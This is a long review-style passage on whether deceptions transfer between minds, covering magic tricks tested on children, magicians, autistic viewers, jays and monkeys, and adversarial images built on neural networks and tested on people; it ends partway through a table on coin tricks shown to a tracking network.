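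A magician can also change a trick's ending to suit the spectator's choice. *Would you be impressed* describes Ricky Jay's Sword of Vengeance trick, in which a volunteer puts her hand on a card and what Jay does next depends on whether it is the one he wanted. Magicians can also improve their odds beforehand. Shalom and colleagues mention that magicians pick spectators who seem easy to influence, and often let someone take a card freely before trying to force one. The researchers deliberately did neither, so their rates are probably lower than a working magician's.

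An audience can't judge how reliable a force is from a performance, since a success may come from the force, the backup or luck. Experimenters avoid this by fixing the target in advance and counting every miss.

Even a force that works on fewer than one person in five can be worth trying first, as long as the magician has another way to finish the trick. A backup that always works may still rely on sleight of hand, which an alert spectator might catch. When the spectator only thinks of a card and the magician names it, there is no hidden move to find, and Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn say the method is then virtually impossible to work out.

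## How tricks fare with different people and other species

If magic tricks transfer because human minds work alike, they should be less effective on spectators whose minds or bodies differ from the usual audience's. Researchers have tested this on autistic people, children, experienced magicians, birds and monkeys. Some were better than ordinary adults at saying where a hidden object was, but not always because they had seen through the trick. Others fell for a trick more often than usual.

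### Autistic spectators

The vanishing ball illusion works partly because the magician looks up as if following the ball, which is still in the magician's hand. Autistic people are often less sensitive to social cues such as another person's gaze, so researchers testing the illusion on them expected it to work less well. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report in their review that it worked significantly better on the autistic participants than on the comparison group.

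Eye-tracking gave a possible reason. Both groups paid similar attention to the magician's face and eyes, but the autistic participants were slower to start moving their eyes towards the face and less likely to be looking at the ball at the critical moment. The researchers concluded that small delays in attention, rather than avoidance of social cues, explained the difference between the groups. They proposed this explanation after the original prediction had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

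The result fits poorly with a simple version of the shared-architecture theory, in which every difference from the typical spectator weakens a trick. A spectator who shifts attention slightly late may miss the cue a magician wants noticed, but may also miss the evidence that no ball left the hand. Depending on the trick, the delay can make the spectator harder or easier to fool.

### Children and older adults

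Jamy Ian Swiss, a sleight-of-hand magician, says adults generally fall for a false transfer such as the French drop, but a child will know at once where the object is. In Scientific American's *Magic Is (Literally) for the Birds*, he explains that children don't make all the assumptions adults make. If he is right, the French drop fails on spectators who haven't yet learned what a passing movement usually means. But this is a performer's impression, and he gives no counts of how often the trick fools each group.

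Children have some of the expectations that magicians exploit. About half of Triplett's schoolchildren saw a ball rise and vanish when nobody had thrown it. Children may learn what a throw looks like before they learn to infer that one hand has taken a coin from another, so a fake throw could fool children who aren't fooled by a fake coin transfer.

In the largest study of age, 167 children and 1,008 adults watched a pen vanish and then tried to explain how. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that younger children were more likely to take the disappearance literally or give a supernatural cause, while older children gave increasingly plausible mechanical explanations. Confidence fell during childhood and rose again in adulthood, so younger children and older adults were both too sure of wrong explanations.

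These answers don't show who was easier to fool. A child who believes the pen has ceased to exist and an adult who suspects a hidden pocket may have missed the same hand movement. If so, the method worked equally well on both, but the effect was different, because the disappearance seems impossible to the adult, while the child may conclude that pens sometimes disappear.

Adults also differ in how they interpret tricks. Their style of thinking predicts the kind of explanation they give for mind-reading and similar tricks, and people who don't believe in the paranormal remember more of the details that could expose a deception. These sceptics may only be better at working backwards from what they saw, as neither finding shows that they are more likely to notice the secret move when it happens.

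### Magicians as spectators

If magicians are harder to fool than other people, practice or knowledge is the likely reason. In *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects*, Garcia-Pelegrin, Wilkins and Clayton (2022) compared the two groups by showing 93 magicians and 165 non-magicians videos of a pair of hands performing two sleights, the French drop and palming. In palming, the magician grips a coin in the palm of one hand while pretending to pass it to the other.

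The participants also saw a real transfer that imitated each sleight. They watched every movement twice, once in each direction, and said which hand held the coin at the end. The researchers had told them only that the study was about perception.

| Spectators | Number | Both sleights | Real transfer (palming version) | Real transfer (French drop version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-magicians | 165 | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Mostly right |
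| Magicians, 1–4 years' practice | 28 | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Magicians, 5–10 years | 35 | Mostly right | Mostly right | About half right |
| Magicians, over 10 years | 30 | Mostly right | Mostly right | About half right |

The newer magicians did no better than people who had never practised magic. Yet magicians usually learn both sleights early, so many of the newer ones probably knew how the sleights worked. Knowing a method is evidently not enough to recognise it when someone else uses it.

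Several years of practice did help, but the study doesn't show whether the benefit came from performing the sleights or from watching other magicians perform them, since experienced magicians have done both many times. Age is an unlikely explanation, because the non-magicians averaged 37, between the two experienced groups' averages of 30 and 45. The five-year threshold is approximate, because the researchers sorted people into broad groups and did not record how much they practised.

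The last column shows that expertise can be a disadvantage. In both the French drop and the real transfer it imitates, the fingers hide the coin completely, so spectators can't see whether it moves. Non-magicians assumed that it had moved, so they were right about the real transfer. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues suggest that experienced magicians suspect a trick whenever they can't see what happened. In the real palming transfer, the coin was visible as it dropped from one hand to the other, and the same magicians had no trouble with it.

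The experienced magicians must have noticed some difference between the French drop and the real transfer, even if it was too slight to make them reliable. They beat chance on the French drop without falling below chance on the real transfer, which suspicion alone can't explain. A magician who suspected every hidden transfer would get all the sleights right and all the real transfers wrong, and one who guessed at random would get half of each right.

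Other experiments support the idea that practice sharpens a specific skill. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe studies in which magicians were better than non-magicians at telling a mimed grasp from a real one. But when magicians mime a grasp themselves, they seem to use the same visual pathway in the brain as everyone else. Expertise appears to change what people can detect without replacing the brain architecture they share with others.

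All the videos in the 2022 study showed one performer, and magicians might have found another performer's sleights easier or harder to spot. But unlike success rates with ordinary audiences, the study shows that some people can learn to set aside a widely shared expectation that a trick exploits, though they then also doubt things that really happened.

### Spectators from other cultures

Of the 55 studies that De Lucas and Duñabeitia reviewed, 22 (40%) came from the United Kingdom. Another 26 came from elsewhere in Europe or from North America, and none came from Africa.

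MagicCATs is a standard collection of 166 short videos of magic tricks for psychological experiments, including tricks with cards, coins, rings, and cups and balls. The clips contain little speech so that people can follow them whatever their language, education or cultural background. A large group of Italians has since rated how much curiosity, interest and surprise each clip aroused, which gives researchers in Italy a baseline for comparison.

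These ratings measure how people felt about the tricks, not whether the tricks fooled them. A spectator can work out the method and still find a trick interesting, or miss the method and be bored. Italy is also culturally close to the countries where most magic research takes place. The Italian ratings make the clips more useful, but they provide little evidence that a method works across very different cultures.

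A related Italian study used machine learning to examine which emotions occurred together, and found that whether curiosity, interest and surprise coincided depended on the pairing of person and trick. For example, one spectator might be both surprised and curious when a coin vanishes but only surprised by a card trick, while another reacts the other way round. Neither the spectators nor the tricks differ on average, so only the pairing predicts the reaction. If deception works the same way, the average success rate across an audience could be stable even though different people fell for different tricks.

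Most evidence from very different cultures concerns visual illusions, and psychologists disagree about it. Since the 1960s, studies have reported that the Müller-Lyer illusion is weaker in some small-scale societies than in Western cities. A popular explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to treat the arrowheads as corners seen in depth, and so misjudge the length of the lines between them.

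In 2025, Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this account in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), arguing that the illusion is not a by-product of culture. They pointed out that several other animals also seem to experience it, although they did not grow up in houses. It also works with curved lines and by touch, and people born blind experience it soon after surgery gives them sight. They also found the older cross-cultural data inconsistent and vulnerable to methodological problems.

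Ivan Kroupin and colleagues presented evidence for the other side in the same year, arguing that the visual environment people live in shapes even basic perception. They compared people in Britain and the United States with people in Namibia, including rural villagers. One of their pictures was the Coffer illusion, a pattern of lines that can look like either rectangular panels or circles. British and American participants tended to see the rectangles first, while rural Namibians tended to see the circles.

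The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the illusions differ. The Coffer pattern has two correct interpretations, and experience could affect which one people see first without changing how the eye and brain measure a line. Culture could therefore matter for tricks that rely on spectators choosing one reading of an ambiguous scene, but matter little for tricks that rely on more basic processes. A half-shell that looks like a ball might fool people everywhere, while a force that relies on the popularity of the ace of spades would not. To test this, researchers would have to perform the same tricks in places as different as those Kroupin and colleagues compared.

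### Three sleights for six jays

Other species are a more extreme test, because their eyes, brains and bodies differ far more from ours. Pretending to throw a stick can fool a dog, and is a crude version of the vanishing ball illusion, as Scientific American notes. Garcia-Pelegrin, Schnell and colleagues (2021) studied such deceptions systematically in *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays*, performing three sleights of hand for six jays, which belong to the crow family.

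Jays are good candidates because they use deception too. They hide food for later and try to stop other birds from stealing it, sometimes by pretending to bury an item that is still in their throat pouch. In the experiment, a jay sat on a perch and watched the magician's hands handle a worm, then pecked at one of the closed fists. If it chose correctly, it ate the worm. The researchers showed the same sleights on video to 80 people.

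In the French drop and palming, the worm seems to change hands but stays where it was. In the fast pass, the worm seems to stay where it was, but the magician throws it to the other hand too quickly for spectators to see. The table shows how often the jays chose correctly, as reported in *Can You Beat A Bird At Spotting A Magic Trick?* (Luntz, 2021). It also shows which hand a jay would choose if it always picked the one where it last saw the food.

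| Sleight | Where the worm is | Hand the rule would choose | Jays' correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French drop | First hand | First hand | 70 |
| Palming | First hand | First hand | 60 |
| Fast pass | Second hand | First hand | 26 |

People were right between 13% and 27% of the time on the three sleights, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The jays fell below 50% only on the fast pass. They were right 60% of the time on palming, which is so close to guessing that it shows little except that the sleight did not mislead them.

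One of the researchers suggests in The Conversation's *We performed magic tricks on birds* that jays lack the expectations about hands that these tricks exploit. The birds have wings and have never passed a coin from palm to palm. But Scientific American's *How Magic Tricks Help Us Understand Animal Minds* points out that humans raised these jays, and that the birds are used to seeing people pick up food with their thumbs. If the jays do lack these expectations, watching people's hands has not been enough to teach them.

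The rule in the table explains the same results without assuming that jays detected any deception. It gives the right answer for the French drop and palming, because the worm stays in the same hand, but the wrong answer for the fast pass. Slow transfers also supported the rule. ScienceAlert reports that the jays seemed to assume the worm had stayed put unless they saw it travel between the hands. The jays also made many mistakes on the comparison movements, which people judged almost perfectly.

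This is compatible with the idea that jays don't understand hand movements, since a bird that can't interpret a grasp may have nothing better to rely on than where it last saw the food. A jay may therefore get the French drop right because it doesn't see the pretended movement as a transfer, whereas an experienced magician gets it right by noticing something suspicious.

The jays' difficulty doesn't seem to be with hidden objects in general. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight. In the hardest tasks, someone hides an object in a small container, moves the container behind a screen and leaves the object there. An animal passes if it searches behind the screen, although it never saw the object there. Eurasian jays are among the birds that have passed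 these tasks.

### One sleight, two possible blind spots

The fast pass fooled both people and jays, but perhaps for different reasons. When people look from one place to another, their eyes move in quick jumps and see almost nothing during each jump. A skilled magician can throw an object from one hand to the other during one. Birds can see faster movements than people and rely less on these jumps, so Garcia-Pelegrin, who performed the tricks, expected that the jays would never fall for it.

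A video of a jay called Homer suggested another explanation. Homer turned his head to look at the worm with one eye, then swung round to watch with both eyes as the magician's hands moved. Garcia-Pelegrin thinks the bird may briefly see nothing during this switch. The video can't show what the bird saw, and testing the idea would require throws timed to different points in the head movement.

If the explanation is right, a trick has transferred between people and jays by exploiting a different weakness in each. The two species would share only the assumption that an object they haven't seen move is still where it was.

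Jays can also fall for a pretended movement if it doesn't involve a transfer between hands. For *Jays are sensitive to cognitive illusions*, Schnell, Loconsole and colleagues (2021) adapted the cups-and-balls trick for six birds, including Homer. The procedure was as follows:

1. Out of the jay's sight, the experimenter puts a piece of food in one of two cups.
2. The experimenter shows the jay a different food and pretends to drop it into that cup, but keeps it hidden between the fingers.
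3. The experimenter turns both cups upside down.
4. The jay lifts a cup and finds food it did not expect.

Each jay had up to 25 trials in each condition. When the food changed, the birds were more likely to look in the cup again or check the other one. If they found something they liked less than the food they had seen, they took longer to eat it and often left it uneaten. In some trials the experimenter faked the drop but had secretly put the same kind of food in the cup, and the birds behaved no differently from when the drop was real.

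Jays are therefore not immune to sleight of hand. The cup trick also fits the rule that food is wherever they last saw it, because they last saw it going into the cup. The experiment also shows that they remember which food it was. Dominant birds were more likely to reject the disappointing food, which resembles magicians' anecdotes about dominant people reacting badly to tricks, but with only six birds this could easily be a coincidence.

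### Monkeys with different thumbs

Jays and people differ in so many ways that their different responses to tricks could have many causes. Garcia-Pelegrin, Miller and colleagues therefore studied three kinds of monkey in *Manual action expectation and biomechanical ability in three species of New World monkey*. The monkeys are more closely related to one another than jays are to people, but the three kinds differ in how their thumbs work.

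Capuchins can press the thumb against a fingertip (a precision grip). Squirrel monkeys can't do this fully, but they can press the thumb against the side of a finger and hide the thumb behind the other fingers. Marmosets can do neither. Their thumbs line up with their other fingers, and they usually pick things up by closing the whole hand (a power grip).

The French drop works if spectators assume that the magician's hidden thumb has closed on the food in a precision grip. The researchers predicted that only the capuchins would assume this, because only they could perform the grip.

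Eight animals of each species took part. The magician showed each monkey a piece of food it liked (peanuts for capuchins, mealworms for squirrel monkeys, marshmallows for marmosets), performed the movement and held out two closed fists. The monkey reached through the mesh to choose a fist, and got the food only if its first choice was correct. The French drop fooled capuchins 81% of the time, squirrel monkeys 93% and marmosets 6%, according to the University of Cambridge. With two trials per animal, these rates correspond to 13, 15 and 1 wrong choices out of 16.

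The researchers also performed real transfers with the same grip, and a new sleight called the Power drop. In the Power drop, the performer pretends to grab the food with all the fingers of the second hand at once, a movement all three species use. The table shows which hand each species chose most often.

| Movement | Hand with the food | Capuchins | Squirrel monkeys | Marmosets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
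| French drop | First | Second | Second | First |
| Real transfer, precision grip | Second | Second | Second | First |
| Power drop | First | Second | Second | Second |
| Real transfer, power grip | Second | Second | Second | Second |

None of the species chose differently for a sleight and the real transfer it imitated. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys treated every movement as a transfer. Marmosets treated the power grip as a transfer but not the precision grip, so they usually missed the food when the magician really passed it with finger and thumb. That last result could be chance on its own (p = 0.07), but the marmosets' choices in this condition differed significantly from the capuchins'. The French drop failed to fool marmosets because they did not recognise the movement it imitates, rather than because they saw through the trick.

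### Why the Power drop matters

Without the Power drop, the marmosets' choices could have many explanations. They might always choose the hand that first held the food, as the jays may have done. They might see poorly, lose interest, or pay little attention to humans. In Scientific American's article on magic for birds, the primatologist Frans de Waal warns that even chimpanzees pay less attention to people than to their own species, which can distort experiments of this kind.

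The Power drop fooled marmosets almost every time, although all these explanations predict that they would resist it too. To reach the reported significance (p < 0.001), they must have chosen the empty hand in at least 15 of 16 trials. So when the magician used a grip they knew, they watched the hands, expected the food to pass from one to the other and acted on that expectation.

The marmosets were unlikely to have a fixed habit of choosing the first hand, because that habit would have made them fail the training. Before the test, every monkey had to follow food that the magician visibly passed from one hand to the other, choosing correctly at least eight times out of ten in two sessions in a row. A marmoset could still have fallen back on the first hand when it didn't understand a movement, and the researchers think this happened in the French drop.

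Familiarity with people doesn't explain the results either. The capuchins and squirrel monkeys lived in zoos that discourage handling, and keepers usually scattered their food. The marmosets lived in a research facility where people regularly handled and hand-fed them. The marmosets had probably seen human hands more often than the other two species, yet only they misread the precision grip.

But the Power drop does not completely isolate the effect of the thumb. Only the French drop hides the thumb, so the two sleights differ in what spectators can see as well as in the grip they imitate. Marmosets may find any large, open movement easier to follow. A better control would be a grip that is equally conspicuous but that marmosets can't perform.

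### How far the thumb explains the difference

Contrary to the prediction, the squirrel monkeys, which can't make a full precision grip, fell for the French drop about as often as the capuchins. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues suggest that being able to make a rough version of the movement is enough. A squirrel monkey that can hide its thumb behind its fingers and press it against one of them may recognise a human hand doing something similar.

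This fits a theory called common coding, which holds that the brain represents actions by their effects and uses the same representations to perform and understand them. Brain studies provide some support. Dancers of capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, show a stronger response in motor areas when they watch capoeira than when they watch ballet. Researchers still disagree about whether this activity helps people understand an action or merely accompanies understanding. The monkey experiment measured choices, not brain activity, so it can't settle the question.

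The suggestion about squirrel monkeys is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If they had resisted the trick, that would have confirmed the original prediction. Because they fell for it, the theory now requires only an approximate ability. The evidence that thumbs matter is that one of the three species, marmosets, responded differently from the other two. But marmosets also differ from them in many other ways, including where the animals in this study lived.

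The small number of trials is less of a problem. If we treat the 16 trials as independent, the true rate of wrong choices on the French drop could be from 54% to 96% in capuchins, but no more than about 30% in marmosets. A few gullible capuchins can't explain the gap either. With two trials each, at least seven of the eight must have chosen the wrong hand at least once to make 13 wrong choices, compared with one marmoset.

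The performer knew what the researchers expected and could have given the animals unintended cues. To look for such cues, two people checked recordings of every trial without knowing the trials' purpose. One of them questioned a single trial, but a third checker found nothing wrong with it. Obvious cues are therefore unlikely, although the checkers might have missed something that a monkey noticed.

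The experiment suggests that some tricks need spectators who can recognise the action the magician is imitating, and that being able to do something similar may help them recognise it. The University of Cambridge overstated the findings when it announced that a conjuror needs the same anatomy as the audience to deceive it. A human hand fooled the marmosets when it used a power grip, and a human hand fooled jays with a cup.

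A more direct test would keep the species the same by showing the French drop and the Power drop to people born without thumbs who have never made a precision grip. If viewers must be able to make the grip themselves to be fooled, the French drop should work poorly on these people. If a lifetime of watching others make it is enough, the trick should work as well on them as on everyone else.

### Live animals and people on video

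The jays and monkeys watched a live magician and could win food, whereas the people in the jay experiment watched videos without that reward. Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain why the people did so badly on the sleights, because they were almost perfect on most of the comparison movements. But some of them may have missed the fast pass because of the video recording. The clips of the other two sleights ran at 30 frames a second, and if the fast pass was filmed in the same way, a throw lasting a tenth of a second would have appeared in only about three frames.

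The monkey experiment included no people, so its comparison with humans relies on earlier research. The French drop's success rate varies greatly between human studies. In the jay experiment, at least 73% of people's answers to the French drop were wrong, compared with about a fifth in most of Cole and Millett's experiments.

Instructions may account for some of this variation. The Cambridge researchers described their magician study, which used the same clips, as a study of perception, so the participants had less reason to suspect a trick than people who know they are watching a magician. Monkeys don't know what a magician is, so they may be less suspicious than students.

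For this reason, we can't conclude that capuchins are as easy to fool as people, or that squirrel monkeys are easier to fool. Comparing the three monkey species is much more reliable, because the same magician performed the same movements live for all of them.

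## Whether adversarial images made for machines affect people

Some magic tricks fool animals as different from us as jays and monkeys. Adversarial images made for networks might similarly fool people, whose visual system can be treated as one more target model. Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so an attacker has to build the image on networks and test whether it also fools people. Researchers long assumed that it wouldn't, because people usually see the perturbations that fool networks as faint noise, if they see them at all.

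A person is fooled, in the ordinary sense, if they see an altered picture of a cat and believe it shows a dog. Most experiments measure something weaker, using a forced choice in which people have to pick one of a few answers even if none seems right. If 52% of answers match the attacker's aim when guessing would give 50%, the perturbation has influenced people, but perhaps nobody has mistaken a cat for a dog.

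### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people with a method designed to help the attack transfer. They built each perturbation on an ensemble of ten convolutional networks, since ensemble attacks transfer better between networks. They placed a layer in front of each network to imitate the retina by blurring the picture more towards its edges. This kept the attack from relying on details that people can't see. They also showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns. People make some mistakes in that time even on clean pictures, so small effects are easier to detect. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, which these networks can't do.

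The participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some pictures were unaltered, and others had a perturbation that pushed networks towards the wrong answer. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its match with the picture. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice. On two networks outside the ensemble, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

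People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). If we count each person once for every pair of categories they judged, 61 of 91 scores were lower with the upright perturbation, compared with about 45 expected by chance.

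In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People picked the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, although the bias was clear only in their faster responses. This is better evidence that people respond to the content of the perturbation, because noise that only made the picture harder to recognise would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

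In a review published with the paper, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) suggested that people might confuse cats and dogs simply because the two look alike at a glance. That can't explain why people did better when the researchers flipped the perturbations upside down before adding them to the cats and dogs. A more serious possibility is that the perturbation hides a telling part of the animal, such as an ear, and the upside-down version doesn't. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls. They accept that hidden details may explain some of the original effect.

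The pictures rarely fooled people who could look without a time limit. Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations small enough that these viewers would generally still name the original object.

### Which of two pictures looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Pixel values changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the networks' answer, in percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

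| First picture | Second picture | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, perturbed to look more like a cat to networks | Same cat, perturbed to look less like one | 3–5 |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object, with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5–7 |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 5–7 |

The third experiment is the most convincing because the researchers asked two questions about the same pair of pictures, and people's choices shifted with the question. Someone who always preferred the sharper or less damaged picture would have chosen the same one whether the question was about cats or trucks. The drawback is that people may have to answer an absurd-sounding question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

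The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at a size of 2, which is less than 1% of the range. At that size, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to build the attack did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation decided some choices and the rest were guesses, it decided about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

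When people had to classify a single picture, they made few mistakes, even with the largest perturbations. But the experiments suggest that some of the faint patterns networks rely on also affect people slightly. This fits the view that non-robust features are present in photographs and are not just quirks of one network.

The shared sensitivity does not seem to depend on networks being built like the eye or brain. The retina layer made no reliable difference in these experiments. Transformers resemble the visual system less than convolutional networks do, yet their perturbations worked at least as well. When people compared the two kinds, they chose the transformer's picture about 61% of the time. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer pictures with stronger edges. The shared sensitivity may therefore come from the photographs, as it seems to between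 separately trained networks.

### Whether people can guess a machine's mistakes

A person who isn't fooled by an image may still be able to tell what a machine would call it. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, with eight experiments of about 200 to 400 people each. In most of them, the researchers told people that a machine had given the pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that an automated search had developed until the network AlexNet confidently gave them labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel".

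When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% still did better than chance. The results were similar whether the researchers asked people to guess the machine's answer or asked "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify even these images.

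*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that counting people who beat chance makes weak agreement look strong. Someone who guesses on 48 pictures with 48 labels will match the machine about once, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. The original method also counted half of the people with exactly one match, so 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the machine. The paper calculated average agreement instead. The table combines its figures with the original ones, all in percent.

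| Pictures | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91 | 62 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| Patterns like television static | 8 pictures for one label | 81 | 29 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89 | 16 | 11 |
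| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Machine's label or a random one | 87 | 73 | 50 |
| Objects with an adversarial texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83 | 60 | 50 |

The two sets of figures are compatible. Nearly everyone picks up something the machine also uses, but when people have many labels to choose from, their choice differs from the machine's for most pictures.

How often people choose the network's label also depends on the wrong labels offered with it. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the abstract patterns and gave people four labels for each. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture, they chose it only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve a volcano, and the plausible wrong labels were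 a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People had apparently noticed a colour or shape that fits several objects, without recognising a volcano.

This is a demanding test, because the researchers picked the tempting labels by eye. The network's confidence of over 99% isn't a fair standard for people either, because the search selected patterns that produced it. But agreement also depended on the pictures. It was below chance for the patterns that other people had rated least like their labels, although the network was just as confident about them, and at chance for a new set of static-like images built to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18.

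Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda image, but they conjectured that when visible perturbations transfer well between networks, people will tend to see the target class in them too. Dujmović and colleagues partly tested this with images that had fooled at least nine of ten networks, most of which agreed on the label. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives suited the picture. An image can therefore transfer to many networks even if people see something different in it or don't recognize anything.

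Zhou and Firestone also point out that people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier has to output a label, which can't capture that difference. When a person matches a pattern to "bagel", this shows that the person and the network respond to some of the same features, but not that the person would ever mistake the pattern for a bagel.

### Perturbations from robust networks

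People respond much more strongly to perturbations built on robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions given adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a network and train it to answer correctly anyway. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

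The perturbations had a length of up to 30, enough to change a typical number in the picture by about 8% of its range. Those built on the ordinary network hardly affected people. With untargeted perturbations from a robust network, people's answers differed from the original category about 90% of the time. With targeted perturbations, people chose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture from the target category, within the same limit, had almost no effect.

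The ordinary network's perturbations had the same size limit, so size can't explain the difference. The result was also much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it didn't depend on a very short glimpse. People were still harder to influence than networks. The researchers needed perturbations about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network.

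These people come closer to being fooled than those in the earlier experiments, because they chose an animal other than the original from nine options without a severe time limit. But they may not have been wrong. If a perturbation gives a dog the features of a frog, "frog" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They could check a hurried answer against what people see when they have time, but researchers who want to fool people who have unlimited time need another way to establish what the picture shows.

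The results suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that people barely notice and more on features that people use. An attack on such a network has to change those features, so it also affects people. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) supported this in *L-WISE* by using perturbations to help people recognize images. They altered photographs of animals to make a robust network more confident of the correct answer. People who saw the altered photographs for 17 milliseconds got up to 84% right, compared with 75% for the originals. Standard tools that adjust contrast and lighting did not help.

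Some of this benefit carried over to unaltered pictures. In another experiment, people learned to tell four kinds of moth apart. Those who trained on pictures with gradually fading enhancement scored 58% on ordinary photographs, compared with 47% for those who trained without enhancement. Guessing would give 25%. The perturbations must have drawn attention to real differences between the moths, such as the spots on their wings.

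Recordings from monkeys show that much subtler changes can affect the brain. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues recorded from small groups of neurons in a high-level visual area of three macaques. On the first day they matched a network's activations to the neurons' responses, and on the second they showed the monkeys pictures perturbed to excite chosen neurons. The changes were almost invisible, yet they often raised the chosen neurons' activity above its normal range with little effect on neighbouring ones. The network correctly predicted which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce but overestimated the size of the effect. The experiment did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different.

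*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used human brain scans to compare robustified and standard networks, and found that only perturbations from the robustified ones followed brain-like patterns.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

Robust networks still classify some pictures very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. They adjusted the generator's input until, for example, one classifier confidently labelled the picture a lion and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures with four classifiers, and 60 people then chose between the two labels.

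People largely agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50%, because the two used for each picture always disagreed and a person's answer could match only one of them. But none of the four stood out, whereas in simulations where one classifier judged pictures as people do, that classifier scored about 86% to 88%. Each of the real classifiers therefore has weaknesses that people don't share, much as model metamers showed that other networks have blind spots of their own.

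Seventeen robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures give a better measure of the overall gap. On these pictures, a classifier agreed with a person 67.3% of the time on average, about as often as with another of the classifiers (67.2%), while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. All three rates would probably be higher on ordinary photographs, because the researchers designed the pictures to make such models disagree. The more robust classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones did.

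Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to natural photographs, and their generated pictures could lie much further away. Their search also looked for pictures on which two robust networks disagree, whereas the 2023 wormholes study set out to change one robust network's answer. An attack on one network can use features that other networks and people share. A search for disagreement has to find features on which the two networks differ, so it tends to exploit the quirks of each. Transfer to people therefore shows that people share some features with a network, but it doesn't show that they sort pictures into categories in the same way.

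The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that individual people may also have weaknesses that others don't share. To find them, researchers would have to optimise images against one person's responses, which is much harder than attacking a network. Experiments that use images made to fool networks can reveal only weaknesses that people and networks have in common.

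## Whether tricks made for people work on machines

Researchers have tested machines with magic tricks, illusions and persuasion techniques developed on people, and some of them work. When a machine gives the same wrong answer as a person, it may process the scene as people do, or it may have learned from people what they usually answer.

### Coin tricks shown to a tracking network

For *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception* (2019), Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues asked a professional magician to perform seven short coin tricks using only hand movements, with no talk or special props. They trained DeepLabCut, a network biologists use to track animals' body parts on video, to track the coins. A person clicked on the coins in about 5% of each video's frames, and the network marked them in the rest. When a coin was out of sight, the person clicked where she thought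 it was, for example in the closed left fist, so the network learned her guesses too.

| Trick | What happens | Fools people | Fools the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Throwing | The coin is out of sight for most of the trick | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Dropping | The coin is out of sight for most of the trick | Yes | Yes |
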